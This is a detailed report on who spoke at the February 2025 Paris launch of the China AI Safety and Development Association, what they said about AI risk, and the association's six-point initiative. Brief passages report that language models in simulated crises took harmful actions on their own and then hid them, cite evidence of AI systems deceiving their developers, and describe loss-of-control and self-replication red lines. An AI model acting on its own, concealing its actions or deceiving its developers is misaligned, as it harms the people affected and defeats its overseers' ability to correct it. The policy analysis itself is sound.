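# Who spoke at the Paris launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, and what they said about risk

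## The association and its launch event in Paris

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese research institutions. Its founders present it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It launched publicly on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit, the intergovernmental meeting that France and India hosted in Paris that week. Six Chinese speakers are on record for the launch event. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar, chaired it. The others were the computer scientists Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Tang Jie; the law professor Shen Weixing; Hu Guodong, who directs an AI evaluation laboratory at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; and Wei Liang, vice president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked technical think tank.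 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who is often linked to the launch, spoke at a different event in Paris.

The list of speakers comes from *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), which the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University published a day after the event. This account (the organisers' report) summarises what each of the six said. It also covers two foreign guests, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation. Other sources cover less of the event but agree on what they do cover. Yao, Xue and Wei were on the advance line-up in DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), which the Stanford project published five days before the event. *AI Safety in China #19*, an April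 2025 newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes the talks by Xue and Yao and places Fu's remarks "at another event in Paris".

The list of speakers may be incomplete. The organisers count over 60 experts in the one-day programme and mention discussions with unnamed people from Peking University and several laboratories, so others may well have spoken from the floor or on a panel. Of the six people whose remarks the organisers recorded, four (Xue, Yao, Shen and Tang) hold posts at Tsinghua.

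### AI safety institutes and China's absence from their network

The most detailed study of CnAISDA is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It defines AI safety institutes (AISIs) as government-backed organisations responsible for reducing the risks of AI. Some institutes deal mainly with present harms such as biased systems or abusive images, while others concentrate on catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a whole society from people misusing AI or a system escaping human control.

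The British and American governments announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom. Both institutes test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking. The British institute started with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Later founders often spent less. Canada, France and India gave the job to a group of existing organisations, and China later did the same.

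China took part in this process from the start, but without an institute. A vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics to Bletchley, and China signed the summit's declaration. Chinese representatives also attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but China was not among the countries that committed there to building a network of institutes. The US Commerce Department first convened that network in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, but China had no formal membership.

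DigiChina reports several guesses made at the time about why China was not in the network of AI safety institutes. Bureaucratic friction may have slowed Beijing down, or the organisers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners. Chinese officials may also have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina does not settle the question, but says the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the obstacle. According to Geopolitechs, a site whose author attended several of the Paris side events, the Chinese delegation saw the network as an American effort to standardise model testing within the West and keep China out.

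Several Chinese groups sought to act as China's AISI during 2024. Singer and colleagues describe rival bids from Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese AISI. That September Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the literal translation of CnAISDA's current Chinese name. An anonymous website with the same Chinese name was also online that month. The shared name is the only evidence of a link to the association, and in late 2024 AI policy experts in Beijing were still saying that China had yet to announce its institute.

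### Eight members and an uncertain tie to the state

Concordia AI sorts the eight members into three types. Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are universities or research institutes. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute are state-backed laboratories. CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) are think tanks with government ties. CCID is the surprising member because it has little history in AI safety. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and does much of its work with industry bodies such as the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to coordinate, or to represent industrial development among so many safety researchers.

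At its launch the association had members and a website but very little else. No one had announced a director. The website was only in English and full of dead links. It named ten "experts" without giving their roles, and its contact details led to Tsinghua. Geopolitechs called the association a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. Four months later Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research team or budget. That October the same three researchers reported in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) that none of these points had changed. By then, however, they referred to the association's "leadership", which they said included Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, with Fu as its main public spokesperson.

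The organisers' report states that the members set up the association "under the support of the Chinese government", but in April 2025 Concordia AI noted that no government representative had yet endorsed it in public. Singer and colleagues found the claim of support credible but could not tell which part of the state was behind it. They thought the National Development and Reform Commission, China's macroeconomic planner, was a possible candidate. In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at that commission, became the first official to confirm the support publicly. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference, he told the audience that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". His statement fits the guess about the commission, but it leaves unclear what the support consists of and whether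 the association answers to anyone.

### "Safety", "development" and *anquan*

The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development first. Singer and colleagues suspect this is deliberate, with safety first for foreign audiences and development first at home. That may be right, but the English report by the organisers at Tsinghua weakens this reading because it uses both orders. Its headline and first paragraphs have "China AI Development and Safety Association", while its last paragraph has "China AI Safety and Development Association".

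The Chinese name also differs from the English one in that it ends in *wangluo*, "network", which describes the structure better than "association" does. Fu Ying used "Network" in an English newspaper article the day after the launch. Singer and colleagues suggest that "association" may have served to avoid confusion with the international network that China was not in.

The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan* (安全), also means "security" and appears in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. DigiChina points out that in the context of the AI summits it clearly means AI safety. Inside China it also has other associations, because the balance between development and *anquan* is one of Xi Jinping's core political messages, and because CAICT was already publishing on AI *anquan* in 2018, before today's international AI safety community had formed. When the organisers' English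 text quotes a speaker in Paris praising cooperation on "AI security", the original word may well be *anquan*, and the English alone cannot show whether the speaker meant hacking, social stability or AI escaping human control.

In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of notes by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues on the 2026 World AI Conference, Paul Triolo writes that *anquan* in China has more often meant public safety and social stability than loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. He saw signs at the conference that this was beginning to change. His co-author Alvin Wang Graylin was less hopeful, because people close to the regulators still described safety as security and control of information. Both men were reporting conversations, mostly with different people, so their accounts don't conflict much. The safety institutions seem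 to be changing their usage faster than the regulators.

### A body for talking to other countries

Singer and colleagues conclude, from dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language documents, that CnAISDA mainly represents China in international conversations about AI, including those with other AI safety institutes. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models. Its members CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing Academy do run safety evaluations, though the quality of these is sometimes hard to judge from outside. Singer and colleagues also see a political advantage in forming a network, since the government did not have to choose among institutions that all wanted the role. In Paris, Fu Ying gave her own explanation for choosing a network.

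On this point, the organisers' description of the association agrees with that of the outside researchers. Xue Lan introduced it at the launch as the body that represents the Chinese side in dialogue and collaboration with AISIs around the world, and the organisers' report mentions no testing programme.

The association was still active on 18 July 2026, when it organised a closed-door evening on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure at the World AI Conference. More than 70 people took part, including delegates from Britain, the United States and Singapore. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) lists the same eight members as in 2025 and calls CnAISDA a "collaborative network". It also promises that CnAISDA will "advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation",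 which is more than the founders had offered in Paris. Yet the evaluation work presented that evening came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 analysis of the AI safety dialogue that the American and Chinese governments are preparing, likewise says that several members test models but the network does not. It cites the Carnegie paper for this, so it adds little independent evidence. It also points out that if the two governments want technical counterparts for their planned talks, the American agency's counterpart would be a network.

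### The event on 11 February

CnAISDA officially hosted the launch event. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, whose dean is Xue Lan, organised it. The February 2025 date is secure, although *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American AI safety organisation MIRI, incorrectly dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, probably because the Carnegie paper, one of its sources, came out that month.

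All the attendance figures come from the organisers. Besides the 60-odd experts, they report more than 150 on-site registrations, though the number of people who attended may differ. They also claim an online audience of over 140,000 for live broadcasts by the state broadcaster CGTN, the newspaper Nouvelles d'Europe and several Chinese internet platforms, but do not explain how they counted it.

The sources give different names for the event. The organisers' report gives the theme as "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application" and, one paragraph later, as "Advancements in AI Technology and Its Applications", presumably two translations of one Chinese phrase. *China eyes global cooperation at AI summit in Paris* (2025), an advance notice that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published two days before the event, uses the first version. Singer and colleagues give the title as "Promoting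 International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development", but they are certainly writing about the same event, since they name the same two institutes as hosts.

The organisers' title is better supported. People who ran the event used it both before and after, although the two sources are not independent, since the newspaper got its information from Xue Lan, whose institute also wrote the report. The Carnegie title is almost identical to that of a document CnAISDA shared at the event, a six-point initiative on international cooperation. The simplest explanation is that someone mistook the document's title for the event's. The published accounts don't rule out that a programme or registration page also used the second title.

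The difference between the two titles matters somewhat. Singer and colleagues take the focus of the launch as further evidence that CnAISDA exists for international engagement, and the title they give fits that argument well. The organisers' description of the event as being about international cooperation also supports it. But the organisers' title omits the word "safety", and the Global Times notice advertised an event about China's progress in AI, its governance strategies and its vision for cooperation, without mentioning a new association or a Chinese AISI. A reader of that newspaper could have watched the broadcast on 11 February without expecting the launch of a safety body.

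## What the speakers said, according to the organisers and the press

Only the organisers' report covers all eight recorded speeches. Besides Concordia AI's newsletter, two pieces in the press each cover one speaker. Xue Lan speaks briefly in ap Dafydd's *Paris AI Summit* (2025), a short CGTN film. Liu's *巴黎AI峰会与会中国专家接受《环球时报》专访* (2025), an article in the Chinese-language Global Times, includes a statement by Duncan Cass-Beggs.

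| Speaker | Post in February 2025 | Kind of institution | Accounts of the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan (chair) | Dean, Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | University | Organisers' report; Concordia AI; ap Dafydd |
| Andrew Yao | Dean, Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and College of AI, Tsinghua University; dean, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | University and state-backed laboratory | Organisers' report; Concordia AI |
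| Shen Weixing | Director, Institute of AI and Law, Tsinghua University | University | Organisers' report |
| Tang Jie | Professor of computer science, Tsinghua University | University | Organisers' report |
| Hu Guodong | Director, Key Laboratory of AI Scenario Application and AI System Evaluation, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | State-affiliated body | Organisers' report |
| Wei Liang | Vice president, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | State-affiliated body | Organisers' report |
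| Duncan Cass-Beggs | Executive director, Global AI Risks Initiative, Centre for International Governance Innovation | Foreign think tank | Organisers' report; Liu |
| Max Tegmark | Professor, Massachusetts Institute of Technology; president, Future of Life Institute | Foreign university and non-profit | Organisers' report |

The list includes no serving minister or vice minister. Wei and Hu have the closest ties to government, both through the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry oversees CAICT, where Wei works, and Hu's laboratory carries the ministry's name. The organisers do not present either man as speaking for the ministry.

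### Xue Lan

Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. According to the organisers' report, he presented CnAISDA as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles the Chinese government published in October 2023. He also linked the event to a joint statement on AI that France and China made in 2024. He said the aim was for foreign guests to understand how China governs AI, and for the Chinese side to learn what other countries were doing. The summary of his remarks includes no particular risk.

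The CGTN film is the only record of his own words. In it he says "the solution is in our hands" and that people can decide which direction to take, how far to go and how quickly. He therefore calls governance critical, above all at the global level. He treats the speed of AI development as a choice, which allows for slowing down, but he does not call for it. Ap Dafydd introduces the clip with the CnAISDA panel, but may have filmed it in an interview beside the stage.

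Xue had put his name to much stronger statements before Paris, several of which Singer and colleagues list. In 2021 he chaired the advisory body behind a set of government-published ethical norms, which say that AI should always remain under human control. In May 2024 he and Yao co-wrote an article in the journal Science that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". He also signed two of the first three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the research organisation FAR.AI names him at the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, alongside Yao and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

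When Xue speaks for himself, he talks mostly about why governments fall behind. The China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), a record of a Beijing forum that same March, reports that he set out five difficulties in governing AI risk. One is that laws take far longer to make than the technology takes to change. Another is that companies do not know what most worries the government and the government does not know what risks the technology may bring, so both sides can be ignorant of the same things. He also said that misusing AI costs much less than preventing misuse.

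Xue gave a similar diagnosis in spring 2026, on a panel that the US senator Bernie Sanders convened in Washington. He blamed the weak international response on geopolitics, slow governance and uncertainty about the risks, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. On the same panel, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences counted Xue among the backers of a statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Xue's remarks in Paris are therefore fairly normal for him. He has long joined collective warnings about catastrophe but discussed institutions in his own speeches.

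### Andrew Yao in Paris and in Shanghai

The contrast is sharper with Yao, who gave the keynote. According to the organisers' report, he began with the astonishing pace of AI and with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheaply built model had shaken financial markets the month before. He said AI also brings "many risks and challenges", but the summary specifies none. He was optimistic about cooperation on safety, saying that Chinese research in the field was booming, its teams were growing, and the international scientific community had "reached a consensus". He closed by saying that people create scientific innovation and that it should serve humanity's future. Concordia AI also highlighted his point that Chinese safety teams were growing.

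The organisers do not explain what the scientists had agreed on. Yao was probably referring to the statements from the International Dialogues, which Chinese reports call *gongshi*, "consensus". FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him as a signatory of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2024) summarises the Venice statement of September 2024, which warned that misuse or loss of control of AI systems could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that scientists had not yet developed the means to control advanced intelligence. If Yao meant these statements, listeners who knew them would have recognised a reference to catastrophic risk that readers of the organisers' summary can easily miss.

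Yao had spoken more plainly about risk seven months before Paris, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. He said that people had suddenly found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, in the passage that Singer and colleagues quote. He thought the destruction could come either from the nature of the computer or from malicious people.

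Yao's later statements suggest that he had not changed his mind by the time of the launch. In July 2025 he signed another statement from the International Dialogues, at a meeting co-hosted by his Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Gu (2025) reported in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* that the signatories cited evidence of AI systems deceiving their developers and warned that systems smarter than people might escape human control. That month Yao also said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, was arriving faster than expected. According to Yicai's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he added that AI safety lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design.

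A month after the launch, researchers from the two institutes he leads co-wrote a paper on tests of 12 language models in simulated crises such as wars and pandemics. Concordia AI reports that across 14,400 runs, many of the models took harmful actions on their own and then tried to hide them.

So either Yao gave a milder talk in Paris or the organisers wrote a milder summary. The occasion favoured a mild talk, since he was helping to present a new body to possible foreign partners at an event advertised as being about progress in AI. The mood of the wider summit had also shifted from safety to development. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* reports that some people expected the safety debate to cool until scientists could show that existential risks were imminent or already occurring.

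There is also some evidence that the organisers did not tone Yao down. The same Tsinghua institute held a forum in Shanghai on 4 July 2024, where he gave a keynote on research directions in AI safety. The Institute for AI International Governance (2024) listed existential threats among the risks he discussed there, along with risks from AI in the informational, physical and biological domains, so it was evidently willing to attribute such language to him.

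Short reports can still leave out important remarks. Sun (2024), in *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*, covered Yao's appearance at the same Shanghai conference mainly as a warning about data security and did not mention that he had spoken of humanity's elimination. The Paris talk was probably milder, but the summary could have left out one stark sentence.

By July 2026 Yao was speaking plainly about loss of control at CnAISDA's own events. He named three kinds of risk from frontier AI when he opened its closed-door evening in Shanghai. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University lists them as misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". The last presumably means that people's own thinking weakens as they rely on AI.

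### Law, general intelligence, applications and standards

Shen Weixing spoke about the AI law that Chinese scholars and officials were discussing. According to the organisers' report, he proposed a law that would balance innovation with regulation and fit with existing legislation. It would define AI, set out basic principles, require risk management and transparency, and give redress to people harmed by AI. Duties under the law would depend on how risky a system is. A month later, China's legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI, and Concordia AI judged that a general AI law was still a long way off. Shen treated risk as something to classify and manage, but it is unclear from the report whether his highest class would include loss of control.

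Tang Jie came closer to the subject of advanced AI itself. He is a computer scientist at Tsinghua and a co-founder of Zhipu, the one Chinese company to sign the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. He described the final goal of research on large models as teaching machines to think like humans, which might take a very long time or happen relatively soon. He then divided the path into five levels:

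1. pretraining large language models, in which a model learns from a great mass of text;
2. alignment and reasoning, where alignment means making a model act as people intend;
3. self-learning;
4. self-perception;
5. consciousness.

Tang placed the technology of early 2025 between the second and third levels. He expected agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, to become central to daily life and work that year, with the greatest changes in scientific research. He called for safety strategies at the model, individual and national levels. He wanted progress to be steady, "safe, controllable, and free of hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents confidently).

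Tang thought the field was already entering the level on his scale at which a system teaches itself. Such a system could acquire abilities its developers did not plan. "Controllable" may have been his answer to this, but it is also a stock word in Chinese AI policy. He listed it beside hallucinations, which suggests that he was thinking at least partly of ordinary reliability. The organisers do not record what he proposed for any of the three levels of safety, so his speech is weak evidence about whether he was concerned about losing control.

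Hu Guodong spoke mainly about how AI is used in Chinese farming, business and industry, consumer services and medicine. He said it would let doctors cure more people. He argued that as AI moves from language models to models of the physical world and to agents, people should develop it for good causes and for all nations. In the summary of his speech, he mentions no specific danger, although his laboratory's name includes the evaluation of AI systems.

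Wei Liang's speech seems to have been the driest, a list of plans, standards and industry pledges. Besides his post at CAICT, he was vice chair of the security study group at the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. He cited China's 2017 national AI plan, a 2024 guide to AI standards, a draft system of AI security standards, a set of company commitments and a safety benchmark for large models. The organisers do not explain what any of these documents contains.

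Two of them bear directly on catastrophic risk. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, released the draft system in January 2025. It maps 24 current and future standards. Concordia AI found that it covers the use of AI in cyberattacks and includes plans for further standards on loss of control, alignment and the safety of agents. One proposed guide would cover building guardrails against loss of control, though it was unclear whether anyone had begun to write it. The draft Wei cited contains more specific plans about loss of control than any the organisers attribute to a Chinese speaker that day.

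Seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed the company commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT. The firms promised to fund safety teams, test their models rigorously, allow more outside oversight and do research on frontier safety. The pledges are voluntary, and Concordia AI notes that they place less emphasis than the Seoul commitments on defining when a risk becomes too great. CAICT asked the firms to report on their progress by mid-March 2025.

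Companies renewed the commitments under CnAISDA's name at the World AI Conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. Elmgren and colleagues note that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. In Paris, Yao had presented the company as a leader in low-cost innovation, and Wei had cited the safety pledge that it later did not renew.

### The foreign guests and the questions from the audience

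Max Tegmark spoke most directly about losing control of AI. According to the organisers' report, he criticised governments and large companies for pursuing AGI without enough attention to controlling it. He warned of "extreme, existential risks caused by uncontrolled systems". He proposed rules modelled on those for medicines and nuclear plants, which would require developers to pass strict safety evaluations and put controls in place before deploying a powerful system.

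Tegmark had already spoken at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in June 2024. According to Singer and colleagues, several Chinese panellists there responded to his comments with enthusiasm for a Chinese AI safety institute. His presence at the Paris launch suggests that the hosts were comfortable with an outspoken warning about AGI, at least from a guest.

Cass-Beggs saw deepfakes and misinformation mainly as matters for each country's own laws. He thought managing extreme risks, such as losing control of frontier AI, depended more on coordination among the few countries with the most advanced technology. He thought the United Nations had an important role in spreading AI's benefits but a limited one in managing these risks. He also called a global network of AI safety institutes key to safe governance, an argument that suited his hosts because they did not belong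 to the existing network.

Liu gives a blunter version of what Cass-Beggs said, without the division of labour between countries. In Liu's account, Cass-Beggs warns that people may create systems far beyond ordinary human abilities and "still do not know how to control" them (translated from the Chinese). He hopes that countries can design some mechanism, process or institution in response, and adds that this will need the world's best talent, much of which he thinks comes from China. The organisers also mention loss of control, but they leave out his admission that nobody knows how to prevent it.

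The audience asked about coordination between countries, the participation of developing countries, and how to deal with differences in development and understanding. The organisers' account includes no question about loss of control. Yao suggested a regular dialogue between developing and developed countries and academic exchanges for students from poorer countries, and he asked the media to carry more voices from the third world. Cass-Beggs wanted cooperation to replace competition.

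Shen answered that China's drafters had always tried to balance security with development, and that they attended to security in order to create good conditions for innovation. He said security should not become an excuse for sacrificing development. On this view, safety is valuable partly because it helps the industry grow. This differs from Tegmark's demand that developers prove a system safe before using it. Nothing in the summary suggests that either man discussed the difference.

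Hu recalled that the Olympic movement had added "Together" to its motto in 2021 and wanted AI governance to follow that spirit while countries pursued faster and stronger computing power. Tegmark also drew on the Olympics, saying that nobody should measure AI development by which country wins.

### How far to trust the organisers' report

The institute that wrote the report co-organised the event, so it had an interest in making the launch look harmonious and well attended. The report paraphrases the speakers rather than quoting them, and its awkward English suggests translation from Chinese. Its exact wording is therefore a poor guide to what they said, especially where "security" may translate *anquan*, which can also mean "safety".

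The report agrees reasonably well with other accounts where they overlap. Concordia AI gives the same topics for Xue's and Yao's speeches and adds that Yao's was the keynote. The organisers also kept Tegmark's warning about existential risk in their own publicity, so they were not removing the subject altogether. The two versions of Cass-Beggs's remarks show that the report is more reliable on what speakers discussed than on how strongly they put it. There is no known second account of the speeches by Shen, Tang, Hu and Wei.

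The press adds little to the organisers' account. CGTN and the Global Times are both state media. Liu gives almost the same attendance figures as the organisers, which suggests shared press material. The trade news service MLex led its report, *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025), with the association's six-point initiative. Geopolitechs does not describe the launch speeches.

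DigiChina saw a registration page before the launch and several outlets streamed the event, but no full recording, transcript or printed programme has come to light. A full recording would show whether Yao named the risks he had in mind and what Tang proposed for the safety of systems that teach themselves.

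## The six-point document presented at the event

The Chinese hosts' clearest statement about catastrophic risk at the launch is in a document, not in any recorded speech. CnAISDA shared it at the event under the title "Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development". That title may also have been applied to the event by mistake. Singer and colleagues print the document's preamble and six proposals in English and Chinese in an appendix to their paper. They label the text an excerpt, so the full document may be longer. The text uses "we", presumably for the association, and includes no individual's name.

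MLex reported the initiative on the morning of 12 February 2025. It called CnAISDA "semi-governmental" and described its members as coming partly from industry, although none of the eight is a company. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, which co-organised the event, surprisingly left the document out of its report, even though it recorded which websites carried the broadcast. No published account identifies who introduced the initiative or whether Yao, Xue or the other speakers helped to write it, so the document is only indirect evidence of the speakers' positions, though it is good evidence of the association's.

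In the preamble, CnAISDA argues that countries want to cooperate on AI safety despite geopolitical tensions. It cites the AI summits and the "consensuses formed within the scientific community" as evidence. Yao also spoke of a scientific consensus in his keynote, and the preamble's wording makes it a little more likely that he meant the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

### What CnAISDA proposed, and to whom

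In the first point, CnAISDA says it wants a global framework for AI safety in which the United Nations is the central place for consultation, while AI safety institutes encourage dialogue on common risks and share good practice. The institutes' role matters because China has traditionally preferred to work through the UN, and a framework with the UN alone would have left CnAISDA with little to do. The point ends with the document's most demanding goal, which is that the international community should keep up with the most advanced systems and be able to curb "the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". Someone would therefore need the power to stop a model from running, but CnAISDA does not say who, or how anyone would decide that a model is dangerous.

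Point two, on misuse, calls for joint international action against disinformation, the manipulation of public opinion, and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and cross-border criminal groups. The work on disinformation must respect "local legal systems", which leaves each government considerable room to decide what counts as disinformation.

Point three deals most directly with catastrophic risk. CnAISDA wants scientists and governments to reach a scientific consensus on risks and red lines. It also wants early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks (risks to humanity's survival), and it wants countries to spend more on safety research.

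A red line is a limit that no developer or AI system should ever cross. An early warning threshold is a lower, measurable level of danger at which people have to act to avoid crossing the red line. As a hypothetical example, a red line might be that no AI system may copy itself onto other computers without human permission. The warning threshold might be a model completing half the necessary steps in a sealed test, after which its developer would have to add safeguards before continuing. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a CnAISDA member, later built a scheme of this kind. According to Concordia AI, which co-wrote it, the scheme has red lines and early warning indicators for seven areas of risk, including self-replication, cyberattacks and deception.

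In point four, CnAISDA encourages research institutions, companies and governments to share information on safety standards, regulation and technical research. It also encourages standards bodies to work together. The heading refers to a "transparent and accountable" mechanism, but the text does not explain who would be accountable to whom.

In point five, CnAISDA calls on governments to make AI safer and more controllable through joint technical work. They would do this through international research networks, scientific plans, expert panels to identify and assess global risks, and exchanges of research and tools. In point six, it urges the leading AI countries to help others build the capacity to govern AI through infrastructure, safety testing platforms, and policy exchanges. China is presumably one of those leading countries, so this request also applies to CnAISDA's own government.

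### The English and Chinese versions

The two versions have the same six points in the same order, but they differ in detail. These are the differences that affect the meaning most:

| Point | English version | Chinese version, translated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep abreast of the most advanced systems; curb the "proliferation" of dangerous models | Fully understand the most advanced systems; have the means to contain the distribution (分发) of dangerous models |
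| 2 | Combat manipulation of public opinion and disinformation | Combat the making and spreading of false information (虚假信息) |
| 3 | Set early warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks | Give early warning (预警) of such systems |
| 3 | Ensure that AI technologies are safe, controllable and reliable | Ensure that the application of AI technologies is safe, controllable and reliable |
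| 5 | Expert panels for identifying and assessing risks | An expert group for identifying risks and for testing and evaluation (测试评估) |
| 6 | Platforms for safety testing and validation | Jointly built (共建) platforms for safety testing and verification |

The difference over thresholds matters in practice because a threshold requires a test and an agreed level of danger, whereas a panel of experts could give an early warning without measuring anything. Anyone who cites the initiative as a Chinese call for thresholds is relying on the English version alone. Even that version only proposes that someone set thresholds, so Elmgren and colleagues are wrong to write that the document "establishes" them.

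The reason the versions differ is less clear. The English was probably translated at least partly from the Chinese, because its odd phrase "the potentially most advanced AI systems" makes little sense without the Chinese, which means "the most advanced AI systems that may exist". If so, someone either added the thresholds during translation or worked from a different draft.

CnAISDA may have wanted to offer foreign readers something more concrete on safety than it offered readers at home. Singer and colleagues suspect a similar motive behind the different word order in the association's two names. The rest of the text only weakly supports this idea. The Chinese version mentions catastrophic and existential risks as plainly as the English does, and a cautious drafter would have cut those words first. The Chinese version is also more specific about testing in points five and six.

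It seems likelier that each version simply used language its readers already knew, though only the drafters could confirm this. Foreign specialists knew about thresholds from the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul, and Chinese officials already talked about warning systems. MIRI quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations calling for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" in 2023, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, used similar language two months after the launch.

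The Chinese text may leave out public opinion for political reasons, because the Chinese state manages public opinion itself and wrote its early AI rules largely for that purpose. A translator could also have simply expanded "false information" into two familiar English phrases. The difference shows what CnAISDA told each audience, but not whether the association wanted to hide anything.

Some differences between the English and Chinese texts don't change the meaning. In point five, the English switches from "AI safety" to "security research", which could suggest that the subject has changed to hacking, but the Chinese uses *anquan* for both.

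### What the document leaves out

CnAISDA gave neither itself nor its eight members any specific duties in the initiative. It did not offer to test a model, publish a list of red lines or host one of the expert panels. Most of the requests are addressed to governments, the leading AI countries or the international community in general. The closest thing to a promise is in the English version of point three, where "we facilitate" cooperation between scientists and governments, but the Chinese sentence has no "we".

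The six points also contain no dates and no means of enforcement against countries or companies. Elmgren and colleagues call this a "founding document", which is slightly misleading because the published text does not explain how the association makes decisions or what it must do.

Such gaps are normal in a short declaration for a summit side event, and a network without staff or a budget could hardly have promised a testing programme. The document shows only that CnAISDA was willing to use the term "existential risks" with a foreign audience, in both languages, and that it had not yet committed to any work on those risks.

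### Thresholds and red lines after the launch

CnAISDA's first large event after Paris was a plenary session on AI development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Four Turing Award winners took part. Several CnAISDA members, led by CAICT, released the association's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) there. It updates the December 2024 company pledges and adds a promise to cooperate internationally on AI safety.

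The framework contains no red lines or early warning thresholds. The nearest equivalent is a request that each company define "realistic" baselines for risk. This is much weaker than the idea in the Paris document, because each company would choose its own level without needing scientific consensus. For large models, tests should focus on general abilities such as reasoning and on reliability in fields such as medicine, finance and law. Companies should also assess how people might abuse AI in "high-risk scenarios", which the text does not specify. At the same session, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the framework he helped to release does not mention these weapons.

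It is also unclear how many companies support the new text. A reader commenting on Elmgren and colleagues' article disputes their point about DeepSeek's absence. The reader argues that the new text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet had the chance to sign, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it carried out the original pledges. Concordia AI counts five new companies joining the original 17, which fits the comment better. DeepSeek's absence is therefore poor evidence that the company had turned away from the pledges.

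Individual members and scientists produced more specific work on red lines. The Shanghai laboratory published its scheme during the same conference, with an assessment of 18 leading models. That week, Yao and Xue signed the International Dialogues' "Shanghai Consensus", which calls for verifiable global red lines on AI behaviour. Both documents are close to point three, but CnAISDA produced neither.

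On 6 March 2026, CnAISDA experts attended a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, a foreign organisation that works on frontier AI governance. According to I-AIIG (2026), the Tsinghua institute that co-organised the Paris launch, the visitors presented research on international agreements about extreme risks and on ways to check that countries keep them. The institute does not say how the CnAISDA experts responded.

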